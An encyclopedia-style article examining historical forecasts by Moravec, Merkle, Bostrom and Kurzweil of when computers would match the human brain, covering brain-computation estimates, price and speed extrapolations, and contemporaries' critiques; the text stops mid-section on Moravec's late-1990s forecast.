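# Forecasts that computers would match the human brain, and how they turned out

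## What it means for a computer to match a brain

Since the late 1970s, roboticists, inventors and philosophers have tried to predict the year when computers would match the human brain. Most estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then extended the growth in computer speed until it reached that number. The best-known forecasts of this kind came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. Some of the predicted years have now passed, but checking those forecasts requires first settling what each forecaster meant by "match".

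### Three claims in one word

A forecaster may mean that the world's fastest computer, whatever it costs, will calculate as fast as a brain, or that a cheap computer, usually one that costs $1,000, will do so. The forecast may also be about human-level AI, a system that performs about as well as people across most mental tasks. The hardware predictions can be checked with computer prices and speed tests once a figure for the brain's speed is fixed, while checking a prediction of human-level AI requires observing what the system can do.

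Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made separate forecasts for supercomputers, $1,000 machines and human-level conversation. He estimated that the biggest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and expected their successors to pass it in about ten years. He expected $1,000 machines to match it only in the 2020s. This delay mattered, he thought, because nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do what any person can do. He thought machines able to converse as intelligently as any human on any subject were up to half a century away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, similarly treated the brain's processing power, the date when hardware would equal it, and the ways of creating the software as separate questions. People who retell such forecasts often mention only one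 date.

A forecast that computers will match the brain can be right about hardware and wrong about ability. Suppose someone in 1995 had predicted that by 2020 a $1,000 computer would have the speed of a brain and the mind of a person. If a computer that fast had gone on sale at that price on time, but had run nothing more intelligent than spreadsheets and games, only the hardware prediction would have been correct.

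A sufficiently clever program could also reach human-level ability on a machine slower than the brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the brain to an old bridge. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in the bridge knows that 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Similarly, a good estimate of the brain's speed gives an amount of computing that is enough for human performance, given the right program, but it does not give the minimum.

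Human-level ability is also the hardest of the three to pin down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though a newspaper might well describe both events in the same words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written for Google DeepMind by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), considers a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is well beyond what an average person can do.

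### Speed, quantity and the cost of training

Early forecasters mostly measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a simple step, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. Later forecasters prefer FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. These operations add, subtract, multiply or divide numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The figures are so large that they are easiest to write as powers of ten. For example, 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second, a 1 followed by fourteen zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the figure by ten, or one order of magnitude.

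The units do not convert exactly. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on whole brain emulation, commented on Moravec's article alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He objected that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test and the chip's design. Moravec replied that the test suites he used usually agreed to better than a factor of two, which is close enough for a forecast in factors of ten. The units fit brains even less well, since a brain carries out neither instructions nor floating-point arithmetic. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle thought neither unit was quite appropriate. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he proposed instead counting operations per second at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

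FLOP measures an amount of computing, like litres, and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres per second. A computer that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The distinction matters because training a modern AI system takes much more computing than using the finished system once. To train a system, its developers repeatedly feed it examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers are good.

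A computer can be fast enough to run a program but far too slow to train it. According to Carlsmith, ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a picture, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At full efficiency, a computer with a speed of 10^10 FLOP/s could classify one image every second, but would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to train the program.

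The classic brain forecasts concern the speed needed to run a program, not to train it. Moravec recognized that training would take more computing power. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once, so that the makers could copy the result into every robot they sold. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 32 years in the picture example to 12 days. But that example is a single image program, and Moravec had no comparable figure for training a humanlike robot.

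### Two ways to put a number on the brain

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across its outer membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike usually triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this effect differs from synapse to synapse, and the brain learns partly by changing it in response to experience.

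The usual round number for the neurons in a human brain is 100 billion, and the most quoted count is 86 billion. But Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the available studies and found that they support anything from 61 to 99 billion. Each neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has about 10^14 to 10^15.

One way to turn this anatomy into a computing speed is to count the signals:

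operations per second = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each synapse, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second across the brain. If a program can represent the effect of each signal with one addition (adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage), it needs the same number of FLOP/s.

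All three factors are open to dispute. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. Robert Freitas, in a 1996 estimate that Carlsmith quotes, used the same method and also assumed 10 impulses per second, but allowed only 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. He then grouped the resulting bits into 64-bit computer words and got about 10^12, which is ten thousand times lower than Merkle's figure.

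Others put the firing rate at around 100 spikes per second, which is probably much too high. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged only 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. One addition per spike, however, may be too few operations. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP just to model how a synapse's electrical effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, but some of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise this detail with little computation or leave it out.

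Many published estimates fall in the same broad region, but Carlsmith points out that most of them are variations on a single method. These estimates are not independent evidence, because a flaw in the method would make every estimate based on it wrong.

The other way is to find a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program can already do, measure the computing power the program needs, and multiply by how many times larger the brain is than that piece. Moravec used the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and arrived at 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing which details inside a cell matter. Moravec defended it on this ground, arguing that the structure of a nervous system can make a huge difference to how much useful work each switching event does, so the number of events is a poor guide to the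 useful work done.

The price of this shortcut is an assumption that the rest of the brain resembles the sample. Sandberg doubted it. The retina is flat, uniform and highly optimised for one task, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in much more computing. When he counted signals in the cortex instead, with 10^14 links, 100 spikes per second on each and one instruction per spike, he got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. (With a firing rate of one per second, the two would have agreed exactly.)

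Carlsmith's own range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of ten thousand. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. A real machine with enough FLOP/s could fall short on either.

### Turning the number into a year

Once a forecaster has a figure for the brain, the rest is a short calculation. If computer speed doubles at a steady pace, then after n doublings it is 2^n times what it was at the start. The forecaster needs the n at which the speed reaches the target, and that is a logarithm to base 2:

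year = start year + doubling time × log2(target speed / starting speed)

If a computer performs 10^9 operations per second and matching a brain takes 10^14, the computer must become 100,000 times faster, which is 16.6 doublings (log2 of 100,000). That would take about 17 years if speed doubles every 12 months, 25 years if it doubles every 18 months and 33 years if it doubles every 24 months. All three rates are arguably realistic, since Moravec put the doubling time at two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

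The table repeats the calculation for other targets, always starting from 10^9 operations per second.

| Figure for the brain (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Years at 12 months | Years at 18 months | Years at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 10^14 | 16.6 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| 10^15 | 19.9 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 10^17 | 26.6 | 27 | 40 | 53 |

A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the forecast date by only 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years. Such forecasts look sturdy mainly because a forecaster can accept a correction that large without moving the date much.

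A large enough error in the figure for the brain can still change the forecast date substantially. Carlsmith found published signal counts from about 10^12 to 10^17, a range of 16.6 doublings, which is as many as the example requires in total. An error in the doubling time is more dangerous because it affects every doubling. If speed doubles every 18 months instead of every 12, the date in the example slips by more than eight years. With a 12-month doubling time, the figure for the brain would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300 to cause the same delay. The doubling time is also a guess about the future of an industry, which neuroscience cannot improve.

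If computing speed rises in proportion to the money spent, a $10 million computer is 10,000 times as fast as a $1,000 computer of the same year. That is 13.3 doublings, so if the speed available at a given price doubles every one to two years, the $1,000 computer reaches any given speed 13 to 27 years after the $10 million one. Two people can therefore agree on how much computing power matches a brain and on how fast computers improve, but still give dates more than a decade apart because they assume different budgets.

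Moravec worked through a case like this in his exchange with Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley. He supposed that researchers start with 100 MIPS each, that full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. Ordinary workstations would then reach the required power in year 20. If funders dismissed all but ten researchers and gave each of the ten a machine a hundred times as expensive, the hardware would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. He couldn't have derived that doubt from the formula, which has no term for discoveries or software.

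Forecasting human-level ability from fast hardware therefore requires a further premise. Moravec's was that computing power was, at the time, "the pacing factor for AI". Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country in the 1990s, and he credited faster computers. He also thought that engineers could find the software by trial and error, since evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, was not persuaded. He wrote that not much had come of the fifth-generation computer project, whose planners had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. He thought that speed and the right structure were both necessary.

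Hanson's objection is harder to answer because it concerns Moravec's evidence. The fields Moravec listed, where progress had kept pace with hardware, were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they believed slow computers limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Faster machines would help in the fields Moravec listed, but that was no reason to expect the same elsewhere. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that under the conditions of 1998 computing power determined the pace of progress.

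## 1976 to 1988: Moravec's forecasts move from ten years to forty

For his thesis at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s, Moravec was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture. It ran on a PDP-10, the standard computer of AI research at the time, which executed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). He concluded that the machine was far too slow for the job and that slow machines were also holding back the rest of AI.

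Moravec (1976) estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the PDP-10 was a million times less powerful than the human brain, and claimed that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He returned to the subject in *Intelligent Machines* (1977), and the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought a version for general readers, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

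### Two routes to a factor of one million

Moravec's first estimate came from vision. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations on an image, such as picking out edges, curves and movement. He assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes see, does as much computing for its size as they do. It is a thousand times thicker than the layer of cells that performs one such operation, so he credited it with a thousand operations per image. He took an image to have a million points, one for each fibre in the optic nerve, and the eye to handle ten images a second:

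1,000 operations per image × 10 images per second = 10,000 whole-image operations per second

On a PDP-10, an efficient program needed at least ten seconds to perform one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. At that rate, a million points would take 160 seconds. To keep up with the eye, the computer would need to be 1.6 million times faster (10,000 × 160). Moravec cut this to 100,000, because a program might save work by applying some operations to only part of the picture. That figure covered only vision. In another essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he added that the visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain, which raises the figure for the whole brain to a million.

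For his other estimate he borrowed a measure from information theory. He reasoned that a device computes more the harder it is to predict, so a stone, which never does anything unexpected, computes nothing. If a device can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states in t seconds, then

compute power in bits per second = log2(N) / t

A PDP-10 can execute one of 2^5 instructions each microsecond, using one of 2^4 accumulators (stores for intermediate results) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, which is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered this figure to 8.5 million because the same instructions in a different order often give the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can switch every thousandth of a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second,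 4.7 million times the computer's figure, a ratio Moravec called "about a million".

Moravec acknowledged that the comparison favors the brain, since it counts every neuron separately but counts the computer by whole instructions. He calculated that a computer with 100,000 components that switched every 100 nanoseconds would score 10^12 bits per second if engineers could rewire it for each task, and the brain would be only 40 times ahead. But rewiring a computer takes far longer than programming it, so he kept the computer's lower score.

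His formula also assumes that a neuron is as likely to fire as not in any given millisecond. If it instead fires about once a second, the top of the range that Carlsmith used, the general version of the formula, which allows for unequal probabilities, gives each neuron about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. The brain's advantage over the PDP-10 then falls to a factor of about 54,000. This is about four doublings less than a million, so the forecast date would be six to eight years earlier at the rates of the time.

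### A million processors for a million dollars

The price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in about 1950 to $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. Counting gains in speed and reliability, Moravec estimated that the price of an electronic switch had dropped tenfold every five years. He expected prices to fall faster over the next few years because manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into stoves, washing machines and cars. New mass markets, such as those for transistor radios and later pocket calculators, could bring a hundredfold fall in five years. He therefore forecast a hundredfold fall in the first five years and the usual tenfold fall in the next five, a thousandfold in all.

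Moravec started with the LSI-11, a small processor that sold for under $500 in bulk. Adding $500 of memory would make a computer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10. He estimated that a million of these computers would match a brain, at a cost of about $1 billion. He expected falling prices to reduce that cost to $1 million after ten years.

To let a million computers work on the same problem, Moravec adapted the engineer K. E. Batcher's design for a number-sorting network so that it would sort messages by destination. Every processor could send a message to any other about once every quarter of a microsecond. The amount of network hardware per processor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so he estimated that connecting a million of them would cost no more than the processors.

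Moravec later recalled a much higher cost. In the preface to his 1998 book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he wrote that the *Analog* article had "implausibly" called for billions of dollars of computer hardware to make one humanlike machine. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he similarly recalled an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion. In both the 1976 essay and the 1978 version he put online, however, the machine costs $1 million at the prices he expected in ten years. The larger sum makes more sense if the million processors are bought before the price falls.

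In the 1978 essay, Moravec also predicted that if software kept pace with hardware, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, around 1988. Fifteen years after that, they would cost as little as a pocket calculator. He expected software to keep pace because large computers would help people write programs, and because intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses, crows and dolphins all solve problems well, though the octopus's ancestors separated from ours around the time the first neurons appeared. If intelligence could evolve repeatedly, he argued, engineers should be able to build it too.

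Moravec's ten-year forecast assumed that prices would fall faster than they had before. At the historical rate given in his essay, a thousandfold improvement would have taken 15 years. By 1991 he was describing the long-run rate as a thousandfold every twenty years, double the ten years he had forecast.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory and was Moravec's advisor, replied within three weeks of the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power then available. That was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. McCarthy also doubted that more power was necessary, since he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence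 if someone programmed them well enough. Moravec later recalled him saying that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in power. But he rejected the claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and he used Moravec's own numbers to argue against it. If seeing takes 1,000 operations on an image and each takes a PDP-10 160 seconds, the computer can fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need only nine hours. Anyone who had a brute-force method for vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture overnight, which would be far too slow for practical use but would show that only speed was missing.

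This is a strong objection to the claim that the solutions were known. It is weaker against the claim that slow computers were holding up research, because it applies only if somebody already has the right program, and Moravec was still looking for his. In a passage added to the 1978 version, he explained that he often had to process tens of images before he could tell whether a change to his program had helped. This took hours, and some of the ideas he most wanted to try would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower. At 44 hours per image, a trial on 20 images would take about five weeks. Slow computers can therefore delay the discovery even of a program that would run well on them. Moravec nevertheless kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions word for word in the 1978 essay.

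Part of the quarrel was about what kind of science AI should be. Moravec complained that many of the field's most influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which someone finds the laws and the engineering follows. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He was still critical in 1998, when he wrote in a reply on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human thought is unconscious and needs enormous computing power.

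### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec soon lengthened the schedule. He wrote *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* in August 1978 or later, since it reports a chess match from that month. The large scientific computers then on sale cost $10 million each and ran more than 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. He estimated that 10,000 of them would match a brain for $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". He expected the cost of computing to fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, which would bring the price down to $10 million by the start of the 21st century.

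He gave a separate argument and a later date for the software. About 300 million years passed between the first neurons and worms, between worms and simple vertebrates, and again between those vertebrates and humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, at intervals of thirty years. He concluded that "truly smart machines" should arrive by 2010. The argument is weak because three dates chosen to match three stages of evolution give little reason to expect the next stage after another thirty years, and the comparison doesn't identify anything that engineers would have to do to get there.

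The ten years of the original forecast passed, and nobody built the machine. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to shrinking budgets for each machine. From 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to run on, roughly the power he ascribed to an insect's brain. Computers became much cheaper over those decades, but the amount AI researchers could spend on each one fell just as quickly. In the mid-1960s American defence money, plentiful after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, paid for their use of $10 million machines. In the 1970s, after the Vietnam War, they had $1 million machines. By the early 1980s they were using $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. The field had many more computers, but no single program had more power.

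Chess was one exception, because its prestige attracted computer companies. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a machine that ran 14 million instructions per second. But according to Moravec's 1998 reply on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, most supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories or to the National Security Agency for breaking codes. The ones that ran chess programs did so only while being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

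Budgets explain why nobody tested the idea that a million times more computing power would produce a thinking machine. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about what that experiment would show, and because it was never run, it was still unclear which of them was right when the 1988 deadline passed.

However, budgets cannot explain why the price forecast failed. In the late 1980s, by Moravec's own figures, $10,000 bought 1 MIPS. A million dollars spent on workstations bought about 100 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of the million MIPS he had promised for that money. A workstation includes parts that a bank of processors could do without, but even if these made up nine-tenths of the price, the forecast would still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The more expensive plan he later remembered was much closer to actual prices. A million workstations would have cost $10 billion, compared with his "a few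 billion dollars".

Personal computers ended the pattern. They reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997, as researchers who could no longer move to much cheaper machines began to benefit from faster ones.

### The calculation in *Mind Children*

By the mid-1980s Moravec thought even a single supercomputer for AI was unlikely. He decided to redo his estimates more carefully for a book, *Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence*, published in October 1988. He later summarised the book's calculation in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991).

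He again began with the retina, this time without the cortex. He compared the circuits in its four layers of nerve cells that detect edges and motion with computer vision programs that do similar work. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to get the same results at the same speed, as much as a Cray 2, one of the leading supercomputers of the time. If the retina sends a million signals ten times a second, as in his 1970s essays, that is 100 operations per signal.

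To get from the retina to the whole brain he multiplied by 10,000:

10^9 operations per second × 10,000 = 10^13 operations per second

Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but the factor looks high for that method. In 1978 he had given the retina 20 million neurons and the nervous systems of animals with near-human behaviour about 100 billion, a ratio of 5,000. With the 40 billion neurons he had used in his information-theory estimate, the ratio is 2,000. Using these ratios would lower the total to between 2 × 10^12 and 5 × 10^12, a difference of one to two doublings, which hardly changes the forecast date.

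He then wrote in the book that if the cost of computing kept falling at its historical rate, $10 million would buy a supercomputer that fast before 2010, and $1,000 would buy a personal computer that fast by 2030. The two dates are consistent. At the rate he gave in 1991, a thousandfold every twenty years, a 10,000-fold fall in price takes about 27 years, so a $1,000 machine in 2030 implies a $10 million machine in about 2003.

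*Mind Children* forecast humanlike performance in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and a reader's summary of the book in Street Tech gives the same price and year. Moravec misremembered the price in his 1998 preface, where he wrote that the book had promised this performance in $10,000 computers in forty years. In 2004 he again mentioned a $10,000 computer, and dated it to 2020 or 2030. At his rate of improvement, the price of a $10,000 machine would fall to $1,000 in less than seven years, so the discrepancy shifts the forecast by less than that.

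### Which year for human-level AI?

Moravec's dates of 2010 and 2030 in *Mind Children* are for hardware. He used rounder numbers for human-level AI. In the book's opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. The publisher's description, reproduced on LibraryThing, says machines will match humans within forty years, by 2028, both in reasoning and in the ability to perceive and act. A description of the paperback on Bookwire gives fifty years instead. Together, these sources suggest that the book forecast human-level robots between about 2028 and 2038.

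*Mind Children* gives 2010 only as the date for the $10 million supercomputer. According to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave 2010 as Moravec's 1988 date for human-level AI. Moravec did predict truly smart machines by 2010, but in his 1978 essay with the evolutionary argument.

By 1988, Moravec had good reason to link intelligence to cheap computers rather than expensive ones, because AI researchers had rarely been able to get the best machines.

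Moravec observed in 1991 that programs could reason about as well as college freshmen and play chess at grandmaster level, but robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do both very efficiently, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps less than 100,000 years and aren't very good at it. He estimated that the ordinary computers of 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

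He therefore proposed building robots in the order animals had evolved. The first general-purpose robots, between 2000 and 2010, would perform a billion operations per second and have roughly the brainpower of a reptile. They would clean bathrooms and cook meals by following fixed programs. In the 2010s robots would learn from rewards and punishments, and in the 2020s they would rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it. In the 2030s engineers would connect the simulator to a reasoning program, and the resulting robots would have most human abilities. This schedule matches the forty to fifty years forecast in *Mind Children*. The early part of the plan was already in trouble by 1998, when Moravec admitted that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. Several small companies had sold robots that followed prearranged paths, but the companies found too few customers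 and failed.

### Merkle's upper and lower limits

Merkle counted synapse operations to get his figure of 10^16 per second, and tried two other methods in the same 1989 article, one of them Moravec's. He assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries the result of about 100 additions, performed 100 times a second. This gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure, because Merkle assumed the additions are performed ten times as often. He also assumed that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain.

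Merkle noted that this agreed well with *Mind Children*, but the agreement is weak confirmation. He took his figures for the retina's computation from Tom Binford, whom Moravec had thanked in the 1976 essay, and he thanked both Binford and Moravec for their help with his own article.

His other method relied on the brain's energy supply. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap. At each jump it discharges a short stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. The membrane behaves like a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, so Merkle could calculate the energy from its capacitance C and voltage V:

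energy per jump = ½ × C × V² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13 farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle allowed 10 watts for useful computing, which is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, and in that time a signal passes through at most 100 synapses and travels about 100 millimetres. That gives about one synapse per millimetre, and since a jump also covers about a millimetre, one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation.

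The energy method gives an upper limit, because larger fibres and fibres without a sheath use more energy per impulse. It is also the only one of the three methods that doesn't depend on a guess about firing rates or on the retina being typical of the brain. Its weak point is the conversion from jumps to synapses, which depends on a single estimate of how far a signal travels during one task.

Merkle's range was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, with Moravec's figure at the bottom. Merkle gave no year for matching the brain, but he thought suitable hardware would come soon. He cited the TF-1, a computer IBM was building, which he expected to perform 10^12 FLOP/s by 1991. He regarded software as "a major challenge". If the top of his range were correct, computers would need to improve another thousandfold, and Moravec's $1,000 machine would arrive in 2050 instead of 2030.

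### Who would pay for the machine

The table gives Moravec's forecasts as he described them in 2004, so it lists a $10,000 computer instead of the $1,000 one in the book and begins with an estimate he first wrote up in 1974. The last row comes from his 1990s revision.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine and price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, a few billion dollars | In about ten years (1984) |
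| End of the 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years (around 2000) |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for his next book, *Robot* | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between 1974 and the mid-1980s Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. If computers improve a thousandfold every twenty years, that adds almost seven years to the forecast. He also lowered the assumed price of the machine from a few billion dollars to $10,000. If "a few" means three, that is a 300,000-fold reduction, which adds about 36 years. Together the two changes move the date from 1984 to 2027, within the range he gave. More than four-fifths of the delay therefore came from the smaller budget, and the rest from the higher estimate for the brain.

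## 1997 to 1999: Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil set new dates

In the late 1990s three writers published new forecasts. Moravec redid the calculation from *Mind Children* and put the brain at 10^14 operations per second. Bostrom used that number as his lower limit and set an upper limit a thousand times higher. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), based his estimate of 2 × 10^16 on the number of connections between neurons. Their forecasts for when the best supercomputers would match a brain ranged from 2004 to 2024. Moravec and Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to do so in the 2020s.

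### Moravec scales by volume

Moravec started from the retina again and kept the 1,000 MIPS he had given it in *Mind Children*: a million edge or movement detections, ten times a second, at about 100 instructions each. To reach the whole brain he now multiplied by 100,000 instead of 10,000, and he gave the new number as the ratio of the two volumes:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 operations per second

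The tenfold rise in his estimate therefore came entirely from the new multiplier, which is rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. A multiplier of 100,000 is less than two doublings higher, and would require the retina to cover only about a third of a square centimetre.

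Scaling by neuron count instead of volume changes the result much more. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 1 million MIPS. Sandberg raised this point in his commentary, using a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies that it was too large by that much.

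Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same energy and material. It should therefore have got as much computing as possible out of each cubic millimetre, however many neurons that took. This is a good reason to prefer volume to a neuron count, but it doesn't show that the retina is typical. Moravec admitted that an estimate based on the retina might be too high or too low. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed it more densely than other tissue, or may have been unable to use better designs available elsewhere in the brain.

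Bostrom thought the retina was probably the more efficient tissue, since edge detection is a simple task that evolution has had ample opportunity to optimise. If so, Moravec's figure for the whole brain is too high. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that a similar calculation for the early stages of hearing also gave about 10^14. This second sample is useful, but it also comes from tissue that processes raw sensory signals.

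Another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that neurons contain elaborate networks of microtubules, tiny protein tubes that might also compute. If they did, he thought, Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina accomplishes, so his figure already included every mechanism that contributes to the result. That answer covers any mechanism at work in the retina, but not one that matters only elsewhere in the brain. Microtubules occur in the cells of all animals and plants, and Duch saw no evidence that they have anything to do with computation in the brain.

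Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history, because buyers weigh whether the next dollar is better spent on speed or memory. He presented the match as further support for his estimate, but it depends on the speed he had already chosen. With Sandberg's higher figure of 10^10 MIPS, the brain would have 100 MIPS per megabyte and would resemble the audio and video processors that Moravec listed as exceptions to the rule.

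### The chess match as a test

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on general-purpose computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so a computer of that kind would have needed

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS

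Deep Blue had one-thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30. Both players would then have had about the same computing power for the game, which would explain why they were evenly matched.

But nothing fixes the efficiency at 1/30. In the same article, Moravec rated a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in 10^14 of the power he attributed to the brain. If people can be that inefficient at arithmetic, we don't know how inefficient they are at chess. If Moravec had accepted Sandberg's figure of 10^10 MIPS for the brain, an efficiency of about 1/3,000 would have explained the match just as well.

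At most, the match is evidence against estimates below 3 million MIPS, because Kasparov cannot have used more computing power than his brain has. Even this limit assumes that he and the machine played in similar ways. Kurzweil (1992) had described how differently chess masters and computers play in a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. A chess master memorises about 50,000 situations and has time to consider no more than a few dozen positions for each move, while a computer analyses between a million and a billion. Deep Blue's speed shows how much computing power its own method needs, and a brain with a better method could play as well with less.

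### From 500 MIPS to the 2020s

By 1998, according to Moravec, a typical AI program had a computer of 500 MIPS to run on. To reach 100 million MIPS, that computer had to become 200,000 times faster:

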